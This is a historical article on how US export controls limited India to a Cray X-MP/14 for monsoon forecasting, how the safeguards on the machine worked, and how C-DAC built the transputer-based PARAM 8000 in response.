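# US restrictions on Cray supercomputer sales to India and the founding of C-DAC

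## How India came to buy a smaller Cray than it asked for

In the mid-1980s the Indian government asked to buy an American supercomputer, the Cray X-MP/24, to forecast the monsoon. Its manufacturer, Cray Research of Minneapolis, could not ship one without an export licence from the US government. Indian and American officials argued for about two years, mostly over safeguards, the conditions that would limit who could use the computer, for what, and under whose supervision. The US government refused the X-MP/24 but cleared a smaller model, the X-MP/14, which went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in New Delhi in 1989. By then India had also founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build its own supercomputer, so the episode bears on the old question of whether export controls hold a country back or push it to develop the technology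 itself.

### What the machine was for

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its day for scientific calculation. In March 1987 Reuters reported about 300 modern installations, all in North America, Western Europe and Japan. Cray held about 70 percent of the market, according to *Cray Research Supercomputers* (1987), a Datapro Research Corporation data sheet for prospective buyers.

The X-MP got its speed from vector processing. In ordinary (scalar) processing, the computer starts an instruction afresh for each pair of numbers. A vector processor applies a single instruction to a whole list, so it starts the instruction only once. According to the data sheet, each X-MP processor had eight vector registers, each holding up to 64 numbers. Its adding unit took six clock ticks, of 8.5 billionths of a second each, to finish a sum, but it could accept a new pair at every tick. Adding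 two lists of 64 numbers therefore took about 69 ticks once the numbers were in place, compared with 384 if each sum had to finish before the next began. Vector processing helps only when a program does the same thing to many numbers in a row; for short loops, scalar processing could even be faster.

A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid, starts with the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at each point, and applies the same equations everywhere to calculate how they change in small steps of time. *Use of the Fujitsu VPP700 for Weather Forecasting at ECMWF* (Dent, Hoffmann and colleagues, 1997) describes the first model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran in regular service. The model had a point every 1.875 degrees around the globe at 15 heights, or roughly 280,000 points. A ten-day forecast took between four and five hours on a Cray-1, the single-processor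 predecessor of the X-MP. The machine's sustained speed, the average it delivered on a real program, was about 40 megaflops, or 40 million arithmetic operations a second on numbers with fractional parts. Its peak speed, the most it could do in theory, was 160 megaflops.

These figures support a claim published while India was negotiating. In December 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* put a ten-day forecast at five hours on a supercomputer and more than 150 hours on lesser machines. The five hours closely match the European experience. The 150 hours matter more, because a centre with a slower computer would need over six days to finish its ten-day forecast, and less than four days of it would then still be in the future. If the job was the same size as the European one, the slower machine was sustaining little more than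 one megaflop.

India wanted to forecast the monsoon, on which most of the subcontinent's farming depends, four to ten days ahead. Its existing forecasts were much cruder. Montek Singh Ahluwalia, an economist and former senior official, recalled in ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby* that scientists had shown Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi regression models, which used statistical associations built on a few variables. Ahluwalia came to think that better forecasts required a computer like the Cray. Some Indians doubted that the country needed the machine and disliked Gandhi's policy of modernising with Western imports.

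### Why Washington hesitated

An X-MP can run more than weather models. A simulation of a shock wave passing through the core of a nuclear weapon, like a weather model, calculates the movement of a fluid in small steps on a grid, so a vector processor speeds up both. Goods with both civilian and military uses are called dual-use. The first Cray-1 went to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in 1976. In papers for the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), since declassified, Under Secretary William Schneider listed nuclear weapons design and testing, anti-submarine warfare and missile defence among the sensitive uses of supercomputers. American officials also worried about code-breaking, which involves repeating simple operations an enormous number of times.

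Fergusson explains in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that Congress controls exports under its constitutional power over foreign commerce. In the 1980s the Commerce Department issued export licences under the Export Administration Act, but many other agencies expected a say in supercomputer sales. People from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice, the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency, NASA and several White House offices attended Schneider's committee meeting in August 1985. The clearest example of how such a group might divide is a later proposal to sell a Cray to Israel. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency voted against it at working level, while Commerce and State voted in favour. No comparable tally for India has come to light, but the press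 reported a similar quarrel. The State Department wanted better relations with New Delhi, and Reuters' sources said most of the opposition came from defence officials.

The existing rules did not settle the dispute. They barred supercomputer sales to countries under embargo by CoCom, the committee through which the Western allies coordinated their controls on trade with the communist states. India was neither under embargo nor an ally, and its record raised three difficulties.

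In 1974 India exploded a bomb made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use both the reactor and the heavy water peacefully, and it described the bomb as a peaceful device. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) called India the only country ever to have made a bomb from materials imported for peaceful purposes. American officials had reason to keep that precedent in mind when India promised to use a Cray only for weather.

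American officials also worried about the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier and, since 1971, its partner in a friendship treaty. The Heritage Foundation estimated that over three years in the mid-1980s Moscow had sent India twice as many weapons as the United States had sent Pakistan. Americans in the talks were careful to say that they did not suspect the Indian government of passing on secrets. One told the Los Angeles Times in May 1985 that the worry was theft by the Russians (*Ties With India Will Improve, U.S. Aide Says*). Pakistan, which American officials believed to be close to its own nuclear test, was Washington's main ally in the region, and any computing power that helped the Indian military might put Pakistan at a disadvantage.

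### Japan, the other seller

A refusal would have meant little if India could buy a supercomputer elsewhere. In 1985 Japan was the only other country that made them, and Washington had already partly dealt with that possibility. According to Schneider's papers, an interagency meeting in March 1984 decided to seek an agreement with Tokyo, and under a secret arrangement the Japanese consented to attach a clause to every foreign sale denying access to nationals of the embargoed countries. The Japanese also applied the restriction at home, turning down three dozen visa applications. American centres had in the past let scientists from embargoed countries use their machines for hundreds of hours, and Schneider was pressing for matching rules in the United States.

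So a Japanese machine would have come with at least some of the same conditions. India still showed interest in a Japanese model during the impasse, and having an alternative gave it bargaining power, since Cray could lose the order if the deadlock lasted long enough. In November 1986 the US and Japanese governments agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale, and by the end of the year Washington was complaining that the Japanese had broken them.

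### From the memorandum to the agreements

The talks took place under a memorandum of understanding on technology transfer. The external affairs minister told the Rajya Sabha (1985), the upper house of India's parliament, that the two governments concluded the memorandum in November 1984 and settled the procedures for carrying it out in May 1985. Writers often date the memorandum itself to 1985 and link it to Gandhi's meeting with President Ronald Reagan. Even under the agreed procedures, almost every item needed the Pentagon's approval first.

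Gandhi put the request to Reagan in person. Modi (2025), in *Truth bombs about climate change*, retells the story from a memoir by Jagadish Shukla, the Indian-born climate scientist who later helped to set up the Cray in Delhi. Over tea at the Waldorf Astoria in New York in 1985, Gandhi explained that India needed a supercomputer for the monsoon, and Reagan agreed. The National Security Council and other agencies then tried to talk Reagan out of it. Shukla was recalling this four decades later, but in his 1987 letter Reagan mentioned earlier conversations in which Gandhi had expressed "a strong desire" for the purchase, and an American promise to sell if the two sides could agree on safeguards.

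Agreeing on the terms took most of 1986. American negotiators at first wanted Americans to operate the computer and to be able to inspect it without notice, which India called an infringement of its sovereignty. In December the negotiators initialled a draft in New Delhi. Its terms were secret, but The Christian Science Monitor reported that the Americans were generally believed to have dropped both demands. According to Reuters, negotiators on each side had conceded more than their instructions allowed and then had to defend the result at home. The two sides had also not settled which machine India would get. India wanted at least two of the latest models. N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, said India would not pull older technology out of "the garbage pit" if the Americans were throwing it there.

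Reagan accepted the draft in a letter to Gandhi, dated 13 March 1987 according to Gandhi's reply. Ambassador John Gunther Dean delivered it by hand on the 25th, according to a note on the copy held by the National Security Archive (1987). Reagan wrote that the December package gave "a satisfactory base for the export of a supercomputer to India". He also offered progress on two other Indian requests: an early launch for a satellite and American technology for the Light Combat Aircraft, a fighter India was designing. The computer was part of a larger bargain, which may explain why India eventually took less than it wanted. Shukla remembered being told that the purchase was necessary to get the other technology agreements done.

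Reagan did not specify a model. Two days after the delivery, the *New York Times* reported that India would get a less powerful machine than it had requested. An Indian official told Reuters that, if so, the Americans "have not been sensitive to Indian concerns". The American embassy would say only that the computer was powerful and relevant to India's needs.

India took another half year to settle. On 9 October 1987, days before Gandhi was due in Washington, Ambassador Dean and the Indian foreign secretary signed two agreements. One covered the sale of an X-MP/14 and the other set guidelines for future computer exports to India, as the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported. Washington had judged the two-processor X-MP/24 too sophisticated to release. Until then, Cray had sold the X-MP/14 only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company.

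Ahluwalia later said the Americans changed their position because Gandhi had set C-DAC to work on an Indian machine and because the Cray model was getting old. The model's age is a plausible reason, since Cray had announced the X-MP/24 in 1982 and the X-MP/14 in 1984. The C-DAC explanation is doubtful because C-DAC did not yet exist when Reagan accepted the safeguards.

### How much smaller was it?

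In Cray's naming scheme, the first digit gives the number of processors and the second gives the memory in millions of words. The figures below come from the 1987 data sheet, except for peak speed, which is derived from *CRI Cray X-MP*. In that account, NCAR, the American atmospheric research centre, gives a peak of 941 megaflops for its own four-processor X-MP.

| | X-MP/14 | X-MP/24 |
|---|---|---|
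| Processors | 1 | 2 |
| Clock period | 8.5 nanoseconds | 8.5 nanoseconds |
| Main memory | 4 million words | 4 million words |
| Peak speed | about 235 megaflops | about 470 megaflops |
| Speed relative to a Cray-1 | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 3 to 5 times |
| List price, basic system | $5.5 million | $7.5 million |

On 12 November 1987 a member of the Rajya Sabha (1987) asked why India had chosen an inferior computer. K. Natwar Singh, minister of state for external affairs, replied that the Americans did not consider the X-MP/24 "releasable" at present. He said the X-MP/14 met India's needs and contained exactly the same technology, with identical processors and only a lower capacity. The data sheet supports his description of the hardware, except that a single-processor machine lacked the circuitry that two processors use to coordinate their work.

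That makes the refusal a little odd. If the danger was that Soviet agents would study the technology, they could have learned nearly as much from an X-MP/14 as from an X-MP/24. The smaller model did limit how much calculation India could do, but by a factor of two at most. A weapons calculation that kept both processors of an X-MP/24 busy for one night would take two nights on an X-MP/14, which had the same amount of memory.

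For monsoon forecasting, going by the data sheet's ratios, an X-MP/14 could have run the original European model in about two to three hours, so Natwar Singh's claim that it met India's needs was defensible. But in 1985 the Europeans introduced a finer-grained model on a two-processor X-MP, the class of machine India had asked for, and by 1986 they were using four processors. Gandhi had been franker in private. In his October 1987 reply to Reagan, also at the National Security Archive (1987), he confirmed that India would buy the model on offer and added, "We hope it will be upgraded quickly to fully meet our requirements".

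This was a modest request in engineering terms. Since early 1987 Cray had offered to convert an X-MP/14 into an X-MP/24 at the customer's site for the difference in list price, $2 million. But India needed American permission. Natwar Singh told parliament that the two governments would consult regularly so that exports kept pace with technology and with India's "increasing capability". It is uncertain whether the upgrade ever happened. A decade later, *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* (Ahmed, 1997) called the machine an "XMP-216", which would mean two processors and 16 million words of memory. NCMRWF's history of its computers lists no upgrade between the X-MP/14 and a new Cray in 2001.

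### Delivery, price and the story of a denial

The Department of Science and Technology signed the purchase contract and a maintenance agreement with Cray on 5 May 1988, the minister of state for science and technology told the Rajya Sabha (1988). The computer arrived at NCMRWF, and the government dedicated it to the nation on 25 March 1989, exactly two years after Dean delivered Reagan's letter.

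How much India paid is less clear, and nobody seems to have published an itemised bill. The press reported $15 million in December 1986 and $20 million in October 1987, and Shukla remembered a "full list price" of about $10 million. All three are well above Cray's list price of $5.5 million, but that covered a basic system without disk drives or maintenance, and the 1986 figure came before anyone had settled on a model, so the figures are probably for different packages.

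The United States refused to sell India one Cray model but sold it another from the same family, under conditions that many Indians found humiliating. Popular accounts often shorten this to say that the United States denied India a Cray. Martin and Raghuram (1996) give both versions in one paragraph of *Fray over Cray*, writing that America had denied India a Cray and that it had "grudgingly sold" one. Part of the confusion may come from a second machine, which Cray built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore but never delivered. India gave up on that purchase after waiting two years for Washington to decide on the safeguards, according to a March 1993 news report that cray-history.net reprinted as *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021).

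## How the conditions on use worked, and why a second sale failed

Neither India nor the United States seems to have published the safeguards on the weather Cray, even after the signing. Reagan's letter to Gandhi (National Security Archive, 1987) mentions the agreement but does not list its contents. In the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1988), a member asked for details of the purchase, and the minister gave the date of the contracts but no conditions on use. After meeting Gandhi in October 1987, Reagan announced that the two governments would consult on later exports "while at the same time safeguarding U.S. technology". Three weeks later, Natwar Singh described the same consultations to the Rajya Sabha without mentioning the safeguarding.

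It is not public whether Americans could inspect the computer or with how much notice, what records India had to keep, how long the conditions were to last, or what would happen if India broke them. This account is a reconstruction from press reports, the recollections of people who wanted to use the machine, the writing of an opponent of such sales, and the terms Washington set elsewhere.

### Piecing together the terms

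The Christian Science Monitor reported that the Americans gave up their demands to operate the computer and inspect it unannounced. If so, they lost their surest checks on its use and needed another way to monitor it. American operators would have seen every program run on the machine, and surprise visits would have left no time to erase anything.

The conditions almost certainly included the ban on users from embargoed countries that Washington had agreed with Tokyo. In India that mainly meant keeping Soviet scientists away. According to State Department papers of August 1985, officials thought Soviet-bloc users were unlikely to risk military work on a Western machine if they believed someone was monitoring it, but might try if the chance of detection was low. The safeguards were therefore meant to deter misuse at least as much as to detect it.

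The same officials were drawing up security measures for computer centres in the United States: physical protection for the machine and its terminals, passwords for all users, and monitoring of use. The National Science Foundation, which was paying for new university centres, objected only to the rules for remote terminals, because there were too many terminals to secure. It suggested putting better security in the front-end computers, which pass users' jobs to the supercomputer.

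A much later document, *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, sets out the complete set of standard conditions that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was using in the 2000s. Before the government issued an export licence, the buyer signed a promise not to use the computer for nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, and not to move or upgrade it without permission. Once the machine was running, its software had to keep out unauthorised people and log what everyone else did. Security staff had to vet users, inspect programs where necessary, remove any that broke the licence conditions, and keep the logs for at least two years. American officials could visit at short notice to analyse the programs, read the logs and check the users.

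The restrictions covered "computational access", meaning the ability to create, load or run a program. Reading stored results did not count, so under terms like these a weather centre could give its forecasts to anyone. India's agreement was about twenty years older than these terms and may have differed on any of these points. The US regulations reprinted by CustomsMobile still required security safeguard plans in August 2026.

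### The watch at the weather centre

The clearest description of the Indian arrangement is in *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990) by Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control and campaigned against supercomputer sales to India, Israel and Brazil. Milhollin called the Cray in Delhi a "single-user, single-use" machine. The weather service operated it, and it ran one program on one kind of data, so an audit could readily detect any other use. Brazil had an IBM supercomputer on similar terms, which took in only seismic data for oil exploration. Milhollin was arguing that safeguards would fail on the next round of sales, so he had no motive to overstate how well the existing ones worked.

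Indian accounts suggest that the controls were more intrusive than an occasional audit. Martin and Raghuram wrote in 1996 that the Cray had been under direct American security until 1994, and that the United States had blocked its use for space and nuclear research. Dasgupta, who was a deputy director at the Indian Space Research Organisation, described the problem in Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing*. The organisation needed a faster computer to turn radar echoes into images of the ground, because its own took 12 to 18 hours to process a single scene recorded from an aircraft. Dasgupta recalled that the weather centre's Cray had "a US-appointed gatekeeper" who watched who came in and what they were processing, and that this effectively ruled the machine out.

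Dasgupta dates this memory to after India's 1998 nuclear tests, but the American watch had reportedly ended four years before them, so it probably belongs to the early 1990s. It is also a little hard to reconcile with the reports that Washington had given up on American operators. Perhaps, as a compromise, Indians ran the computer while someone acceptable to Washington controlled admission. A US-appointed gatekeeper also need not have been American.

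The best-known refusal came to light in May 1992. According to Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, the Times of India reported that Indian aeronautical engineers working on the Light Combat Aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles had been refused use of the weather Cray for "urgent calculations". The Indian press blamed "American highhandedness", while Cray officials cited the same articles as evidence that the safeguards worked.

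Both had a point. The safeguards were supposed to prevent missile work. The combat aircraft was a harder case, because Reagan had offered American technology for it in the same letter that accepted the sale of the computer. But the airflow around a fuselage is calculated in basically the same way as the airflow around a missile's body, as Milhollin pointed out about a Brazilian aircraft maker, so an inspector looking at the program might not be able to tell which it was for. Turning away all the engineers was a crude rule, but a gatekeeper could apply it.

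### What monitoring could catch, and what it cost

A weather centre is about the easiest supercomputer site to police. It runs much the same program every day on the same kinds of data, so an extra job shows up in the log as hours not needed for the forecast. India also depended on Cray for maintenance and system software, which would have made a serious breach risky even if no inspector noticed it. Johnston (1998) argues in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that early controls worked partly because the machines were large and few, and needed prolonged support from the manufacturer.

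Monitoring is much less effective against people who have a legitimate reason to use the machine. Milhollin cites a congressional investigation, which revealed in October 1988 that two Israelis who had been refused entry to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had reached one of its Crays over an access line from a friendly technician's garage. They worked on a design for detonating a nuclear weapon and finished it before leaving the country. Since this happened at a weapons laboratory, a password system at a university offered little reassurance.

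The conditions mostly deprived India of computer time. If the daily forecast took the two or three hours estimated earlier for the first European model, much of the day remained, even after the meteorologists' research and testing. India could not lend those hours to its space agency, as another country might have, even for work on radar images that had no obvious connection to bombs. Nobody seems to have published usage figures for the Cray, so it is impossible to tell how many hours were wasted.

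### Cray No. 1205

The next proposed customers were the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and the Indian Institute of Technology. Like most research institutes, they wanted a computer that many people could use for many purposes. Such a machine would have had none of the features that made the Delhi machine easy to audit. Milhollin noted in The Washington Post (1990) that both institutes were studying stresses on rocket bodies and supersonic combustion, and that there was a project to model solid rocket fuel performance on a computer. The director of the CIA had told Congress in May 1989 that India appeared to be working on a hydrogen bomb.

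Milhollin also argued that the sales would break an agreement with Japan not to supply developing countries that rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is hard to reconcile with Reagan's approval of the weather Cray, since India had already rejected the treaty by then. The State Department papers don't mention such an agreement.

The government was split, as it had been in the 1980s, but some agencies had changed position. In April 1990 Milhollin listed Commerce and State as the main supporters of the exports and complained that even the Pentagon, which had vetoed them all under Reagan, now favoured them. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency still opposed them, with help from the Energy Department. The following winter, Milhollin wrote in the Wisconsin Academy Review that the Pentagon was again among the opponents.

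Without waiting for the outcome, Cray built an X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in about 1990, serial number 1205, priced at $10 million. Auerbach did not give the number of processors, but it was probably another single-processor machine. He wrote that the newest Indian supercomputer was 28 times as powerful as this X-MP. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993), a repost of a trade newsletter, gives the Indian computer's peak speed as 6 gigaflops, or 6 billion operations a second. Dividing that by 28 gives about 214 megaflops for the X-MP, close to the 235 or so of an X-MP/14. If the X-MP did have a single processor, the dispute was over a computer roughly as powerful as the one India already had.

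The officials argued for two years about how to keep the machine from being used on nuclear weapons and missiles. Halan reports, though Auerbach does not, that Washington proposed placing Cray representatives at the institute to make sure nobody used the computer for weapons work, and that the Indian government refused. India had resisted a similar demand, for American operators, in 1986. The proposal was a fairly natural response to the audit problem, because if logs could not distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, someone with technical knowledge would have to be there to judge. Employees of a foreign company would then have been looking over the research of the institute's whole faculty.

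India withdrew from the sale in December 1992. Cray could not find another buyer because $10 million would now buy one of its newer models. By March 1993, No. 1205 was in the company's Wisconsin factory with its outer panels off, and staff were using it to test replacement parts for other machines. Auerbach blamed "stubborn foot dragging" by arms control specialists, while Milhollin thought the policy had been vindicated.

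Washington never had to refuse the licence, which seems to have been typical of its dealings with India. The Wisconsin Project's *India* cites a congressional audit of applications to export nuclear-related dual-use equipment there between 1988 and 1992. The government approved about 77 percent and denied fewer than 2 percent. The remaining fifth or so were still pending or had ended in some other way, such as cancellation or return without action. These figures cover much more than supercomputers, but they show that counting denials is a poor way to judge a control system in which an application can fail through delay alone. Delay is especially damaging to a computer sale because the machine loses value every year it sits in a factory.

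### The rules loosen, and IBM gets in

American officials had to keep changing their definition of a supercomputer because ordinary machines kept getting faster. In 1990, according to Johnston, the Commerce Department set thresholds of 100, 150 and 300 megaflops for different groups of countries. Later rules used MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, which measured a machine's theoretical peak speed. In autumn 1993 the Clinton administration, under pressure from computer manufacturers, raised the threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS.

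According to the Wisconsin Project's *Fire Sale*, computers sold to India in 1995 needed a licence only if they exceeded 500 million operations per second. The units are not identical, but a one-processor X-MP would have fallen far below this new limit, which may be why American monitoring in Delhi ended in 1994. Cray could probably have shipped No. 1205 without a licence less than three years after India gave up on it.

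In January 1996 the administration replaced the existing limits with a system that sorted countries into four tiers. The table is based on *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

| Tier | Countries | When a seller needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | Never |
| 2 | Parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
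| 3 | India, Pakistan, China, Russia and others | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; from 2,000 MTOPS for buyers linked to the military or to weapons of mass destruction |
| 4 | Countries Washington associated with terrorism | Sales essentially banned |

The important change for India was that the seller now judged whether a customer for a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS was civilian. Critics quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* thought the government should do this. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, computers below 7,000 MTOPS also no longer needed a security plan, which allowed a sale to an Israeli site that Americans could not enter.

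By then IBM had succeeded where Cray had failed. The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998) reports that in 1994 IBM installed, with a licence, a computer at the Indian Institute of Science. It could perform 1.4 billion operations per second, about six times the likely speed of No. 1205. IBM upgraded it to 3.2 billion in March 1997 and 5.8 billion in June, this time without a licence, on the grounds that the institute was a civilian buyer.

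The question of whether it was one had held up Cray. Tech Monitor reported in May 1998 that the institute's computing centre was not on the US government's published list of buyers of concern, but that Britain had named it in February as a procurer for weapons programmes. The British list came too late to guide IBM in 1997, but the company could have learned of the institute's rocket research from the public argument over No. 1205. IBM said it had no indication of anything but university research.

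Tech Monitor also put the machine at more than 11,000 MTOPS, nearly double the figure in *Made in America?*, which relied on an IBM spokesman. The difference matters because even a civilian buyer in India needed a licence for a machine above 7,000 MTOPS.

Congress partly reversed the relaxation in late 1997, after American computers were found in Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* explains that sellers had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a machine in the middle range to a tier 3 country. Other agencies had ten days to object, and if any did, the seller had to apply for a formal licence. In June 1998, weeks after India's nuclear tests, the US Customs Service opened an investigation into IBM's upgrades in Bangalore. According to GAO, the Energy Department concluded that month that data from the tests might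 help India make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in its weapons programme.

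## How C-DAC was founded and how the PARAM 8000 worked

In November 1987, a month after signing for the X-MP/14, the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing Technology (C-DACT) to build a supercomputer in India. It was renamed C-DAC in March 1988, which Frontline's *A success story* gives as the founding date, and formally began its first project that August. Published accounts use all three dates. Because the project was to last three years, August is the date to use when judging whether C-DAC kept to its schedule.

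Vijay Bhatkar, C-DAC's executive director, ran the project from the Poona University campus in Pune. He described its progress in *Parallel computing* (Bhatkar, 1990), a paper in the proceedings of a Zurich conference, *CONPAR 90* (Burkhart, 1990). A few years later, L. M. Patnaik, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Science, wrote in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* that C-DAC had started "almost from scratch", with very little knowledge of the field.

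Bhatkar put the budget at about 300 million rupees, or $20 million, while Patnaik put it at 375 million rupees, or about $12 million. Patnaik's figure is higher in rupees but lower in dollars because he converted at about 31 rupees to the dollar and Bhatkar at 15. At Bhatkar's rate, 375 million rupees would have been $25 million. The rupee had lost about half its value against the dollar by the time Patnaik's chapter appeared in a United Nations volume by Szymanski, Patnaik and Song (1996).

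Bhatkar's figure of 300 million is probably more reliable, since he was spending the money when he wrote. C-DAC's director general gave the same amount in Business Today's *C-DAC supercomputers striving for supremacy* (2012), as did Kuvelkar, a senior C-DAC engineer, in *Supercomputing in India* (2019). Frontline has also reported 320 million. By any of these figures, the programme cost at least about as much as the highest press estimate for the weather Cray, although the money also paid for a design team and its software.

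In return, C-DAC was to design a parallel computer with a peak speed above 1,000 megaflops, or one gigaflop, bring it into commercial production and demonstrate it on problems of national importance. This was ambitious for India, where, by Patnaik's account, no computer then had a peak of even 10 megaflops. The numerical target covered only peak speed; for sustained speed, Kuvelkar lists the goal as "plausible" performance on a range of applications, without a number.

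### Why C-DAC did not copy the Cray

The X-MP/14 depended on one extremely fast processor. To copy it, C-DAC would have had to design that processor and find a manufacturer for it. A parallel computer gets its speed by dividing a problem among many slower processors, called nodes, which C-DAC could buy. C-DAC chose the transputer, a chip made by the British company Inmos. Inmos's *Transputer Databook* (1988) lists 20 megahertz among the chip's speeds. At that speed, each clock cycle took 50 nanoseconds, about six times as long as on the Cray.

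Bhatkar wrote that parallel computing had been the obvious route "right from the begining". C-DAC wanted components it could be sure of getting and a machine it could expand a few nodes at a time. It also wanted scientists to start converting their programs before the full computer was ready, which they could do on a personal computer fitted with a four-transputer board. Bhatkar thought India's advantage lay in its relatively cheap engineers. A parallel computer needs a lot of engineering labour, because a program written for one processor runs no faster on 256 until someone works out how to divide it.

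In 1988 it was unclear how many programs would divide well across nodes, but the early evidence was good. Fox, who reviewed work on parallel machines at the end of the 1980s, reported that 90 percent of the applications he surveyed could use many nodes efficiently.

At first C-DAC had trouble getting any parallel hardware to learn on, so its engineers wrote CODE, a 40,000-line program that let people write and test parallel programs on an ordinary personal computer. C-DAC later sold CODE as a product.

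### Inside the machine

Each transputer was a single chip containing a processor, a little memory and circuits for communicating with other transputers. The T800 model, which C-DAC used along with the similar T805, also had a unit for arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. Its on-chip memory held 4 kilobytes, enough for about 500 such numbers at full precision. Everything else had to be stored in separate memory chips, which took longer to access.

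Each node in the PARAM 8000 had its own memory and could not read another node's. If it needed data held by another node, that node had to send it in a message. In Occam, the programming language developed alongside the transputer, a message passes only when both sender and receiver are ready, so whichever is ready first has to wait.

The first European weather model, for example, had a grid of 192 points around the globe and 96 from pole to pole. Divided among 256 nodes, that would give each node a patch of 12 points by 6, or 72 columns of air. The node could calculate the middle of its patch alone, but at the edges it would need its neighbours' latest values at every time step. Dividing the work among more nodes makes a larger share of it depend on these messages. With 64 nodes, 68 of the 288 columns in each patch would be on an edge, compared with 32 of 72 with 256 nodes.

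Sending data between nodes was slow compared with doing arithmetic. Each transputer had four links, and Bhandarkar (1999), describing the PARAM in an online discussion among specialists, gave their speed as 10 million bits per second in each direction. At that rate, a 64-bit number takes at least 6.4 microseconds to cross a link, long enough for a node at peak speed to do 27 arithmetic operations. A program therefore had to do many calculations for each number it sent, or do other calculations while the number was in transit.

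C-DAC grouped the nodes into clusters of up to 64, with switches connecting the nodes within each cluster and more switches connecting the clusters. Users could change the connections in software to suit the problem, linking each node to up to four others. A grid would suit a weather model, while C-DAC's physicists found that a ring worked best for simulating the motion of molecules. The operators could also divide the nodes among several users. People used the machine through an ordinary computer, such as a Sun workstation, which passed the heavy calculation to the transputers.

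The software Inmos supplied had serious gaps. A node could exchange messages only with the nodes directly connected to it, and only one node could use the disks. Programmers also could not see which processors were busy or idle. C-DAC therefore wrote its own programming environment, which Bhatkar called APEX in 1990 and Patnaik later called PARAS, after a mythical stone that turns iron into gold. It included versions of Fortran and C extended for parallel programming, a debugger and a display of each processor's load. C-DAC also designed a storage system that pooled many disks so that nodes would not have to wait for data.

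### What was Indian and what was imported

Patnaik wrote that C-DAC developed everything itself and that "only the chips were imported". The circuit boards, the switching network, the overall system design and most of the software were therefore Indian. He wrote that the PARAM 8000 and its successor together took more than 300 person-years of work and over a million lines of code. Kuvelkar gives 300 person-years for the PARAM 8000 alone.

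A million lines of code is a surprisingly large amount for 300 person-years of work. In the keynote address at the Zurich conference, also printed in Burkhart, A. P. Speiser said that programmers on large systems each produced 1,000 to 3,000 lines a year. Even if none of the 300 person-years had gone into hardware, C-DAC's staff would have had to write about 3,300 lines per person per year. The total may well include work by outsiders, since C-DAC contracted some of its system software to Indian companies, and more than 20 universities, laboratories and firms helped convert scientific programs.

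The transputer, which did the PARAM 8000's arithmetic, was imported. Dasgupta, the former space official, recalled in Geospatial World that it was "an English device and hence not under the US embargo". This is plausible, though it is only a recollection. Britain belonged to CoCom, but CoCom's embargo did not cover India. A single transputer also had a peak speed of only about 4 megaflops, while the lowest American threshold for a supercomputer in 1990 was 100.

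### How fast it was

Patnaik gives the peak speed of a node as 4.25 megaflops. With 256 nodes, the PARAM 8000 therefore had a peak of 1,088 megaflops, just above the target. On real programs it sustained between 100 and 200 megaflops, or roughly 9 to 18 percent of the peak.

Some of the loss came from messages, and some from work that could not be divided. If 2 percent of a program has to run on one node while the others wait, 256 nodes will finish it about 42 times faster than one node would, which is 16 percent of the ideal speedup. Dividing the work unevenly has a similar effect, because the other nodes have to wait for the one with the most to do.

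But the nodes were probably a large part of the problem. Patnaik says that many programs scaled extremely well, speeding up almost in proportion to the number of nodes. If that was true all the way to 256 nodes, messages and waiting cannot have taken much time. A sustained 100 to 200 megaflops is only 0.4 to 0.8 megaflops per node, so each transputer must have been running far below its peak even when it had plenty to do. A transputer reaches its peak only if its arithmetic unit is never idle, which is hard to achieve when most of the data is in slower memory outside the chip. C-DAC seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it decided in early 1992 that the node was underpowered. However, the good scaling that Bhatkar reported in 1990 came from tests on 32 nodes or fewer, where messages matter less.

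Any comparison with the X-MP/14 is approximate, because nobody seems to have published results for the same program on both machines. The Cray-1 ran the first European weather model at 40 megaflops. Multiplying that by Cray's own ratio of 1.5 to 2.5 suggests 60 to 100 megaflops for the X-MP/14.

| | PARAM 8000 | Cray X-MP/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached its users | 1991 | 1989 |
| Processors | 256 transputers | 1 vector processor |
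| Peak speed | 1,088 megaflops | about 235 megaflops |
| Sustained speed | 100 to 200 megaflops | perhaps 60 to 100 megaflops |
| Sustained as a share of peak | 9 to 18 percent | perhaps 26 to 43 percent |

The PARAM's peak speed was more than four times the Cray's, but its sustained speed was only between one and about three times the Cray's. That is still a respectable result for a first machine, although it came two years after the Cray arrived in Delhi and seven years after Cray announced that model. The PARAM's sustained figures also come from programs already rewritten for it.

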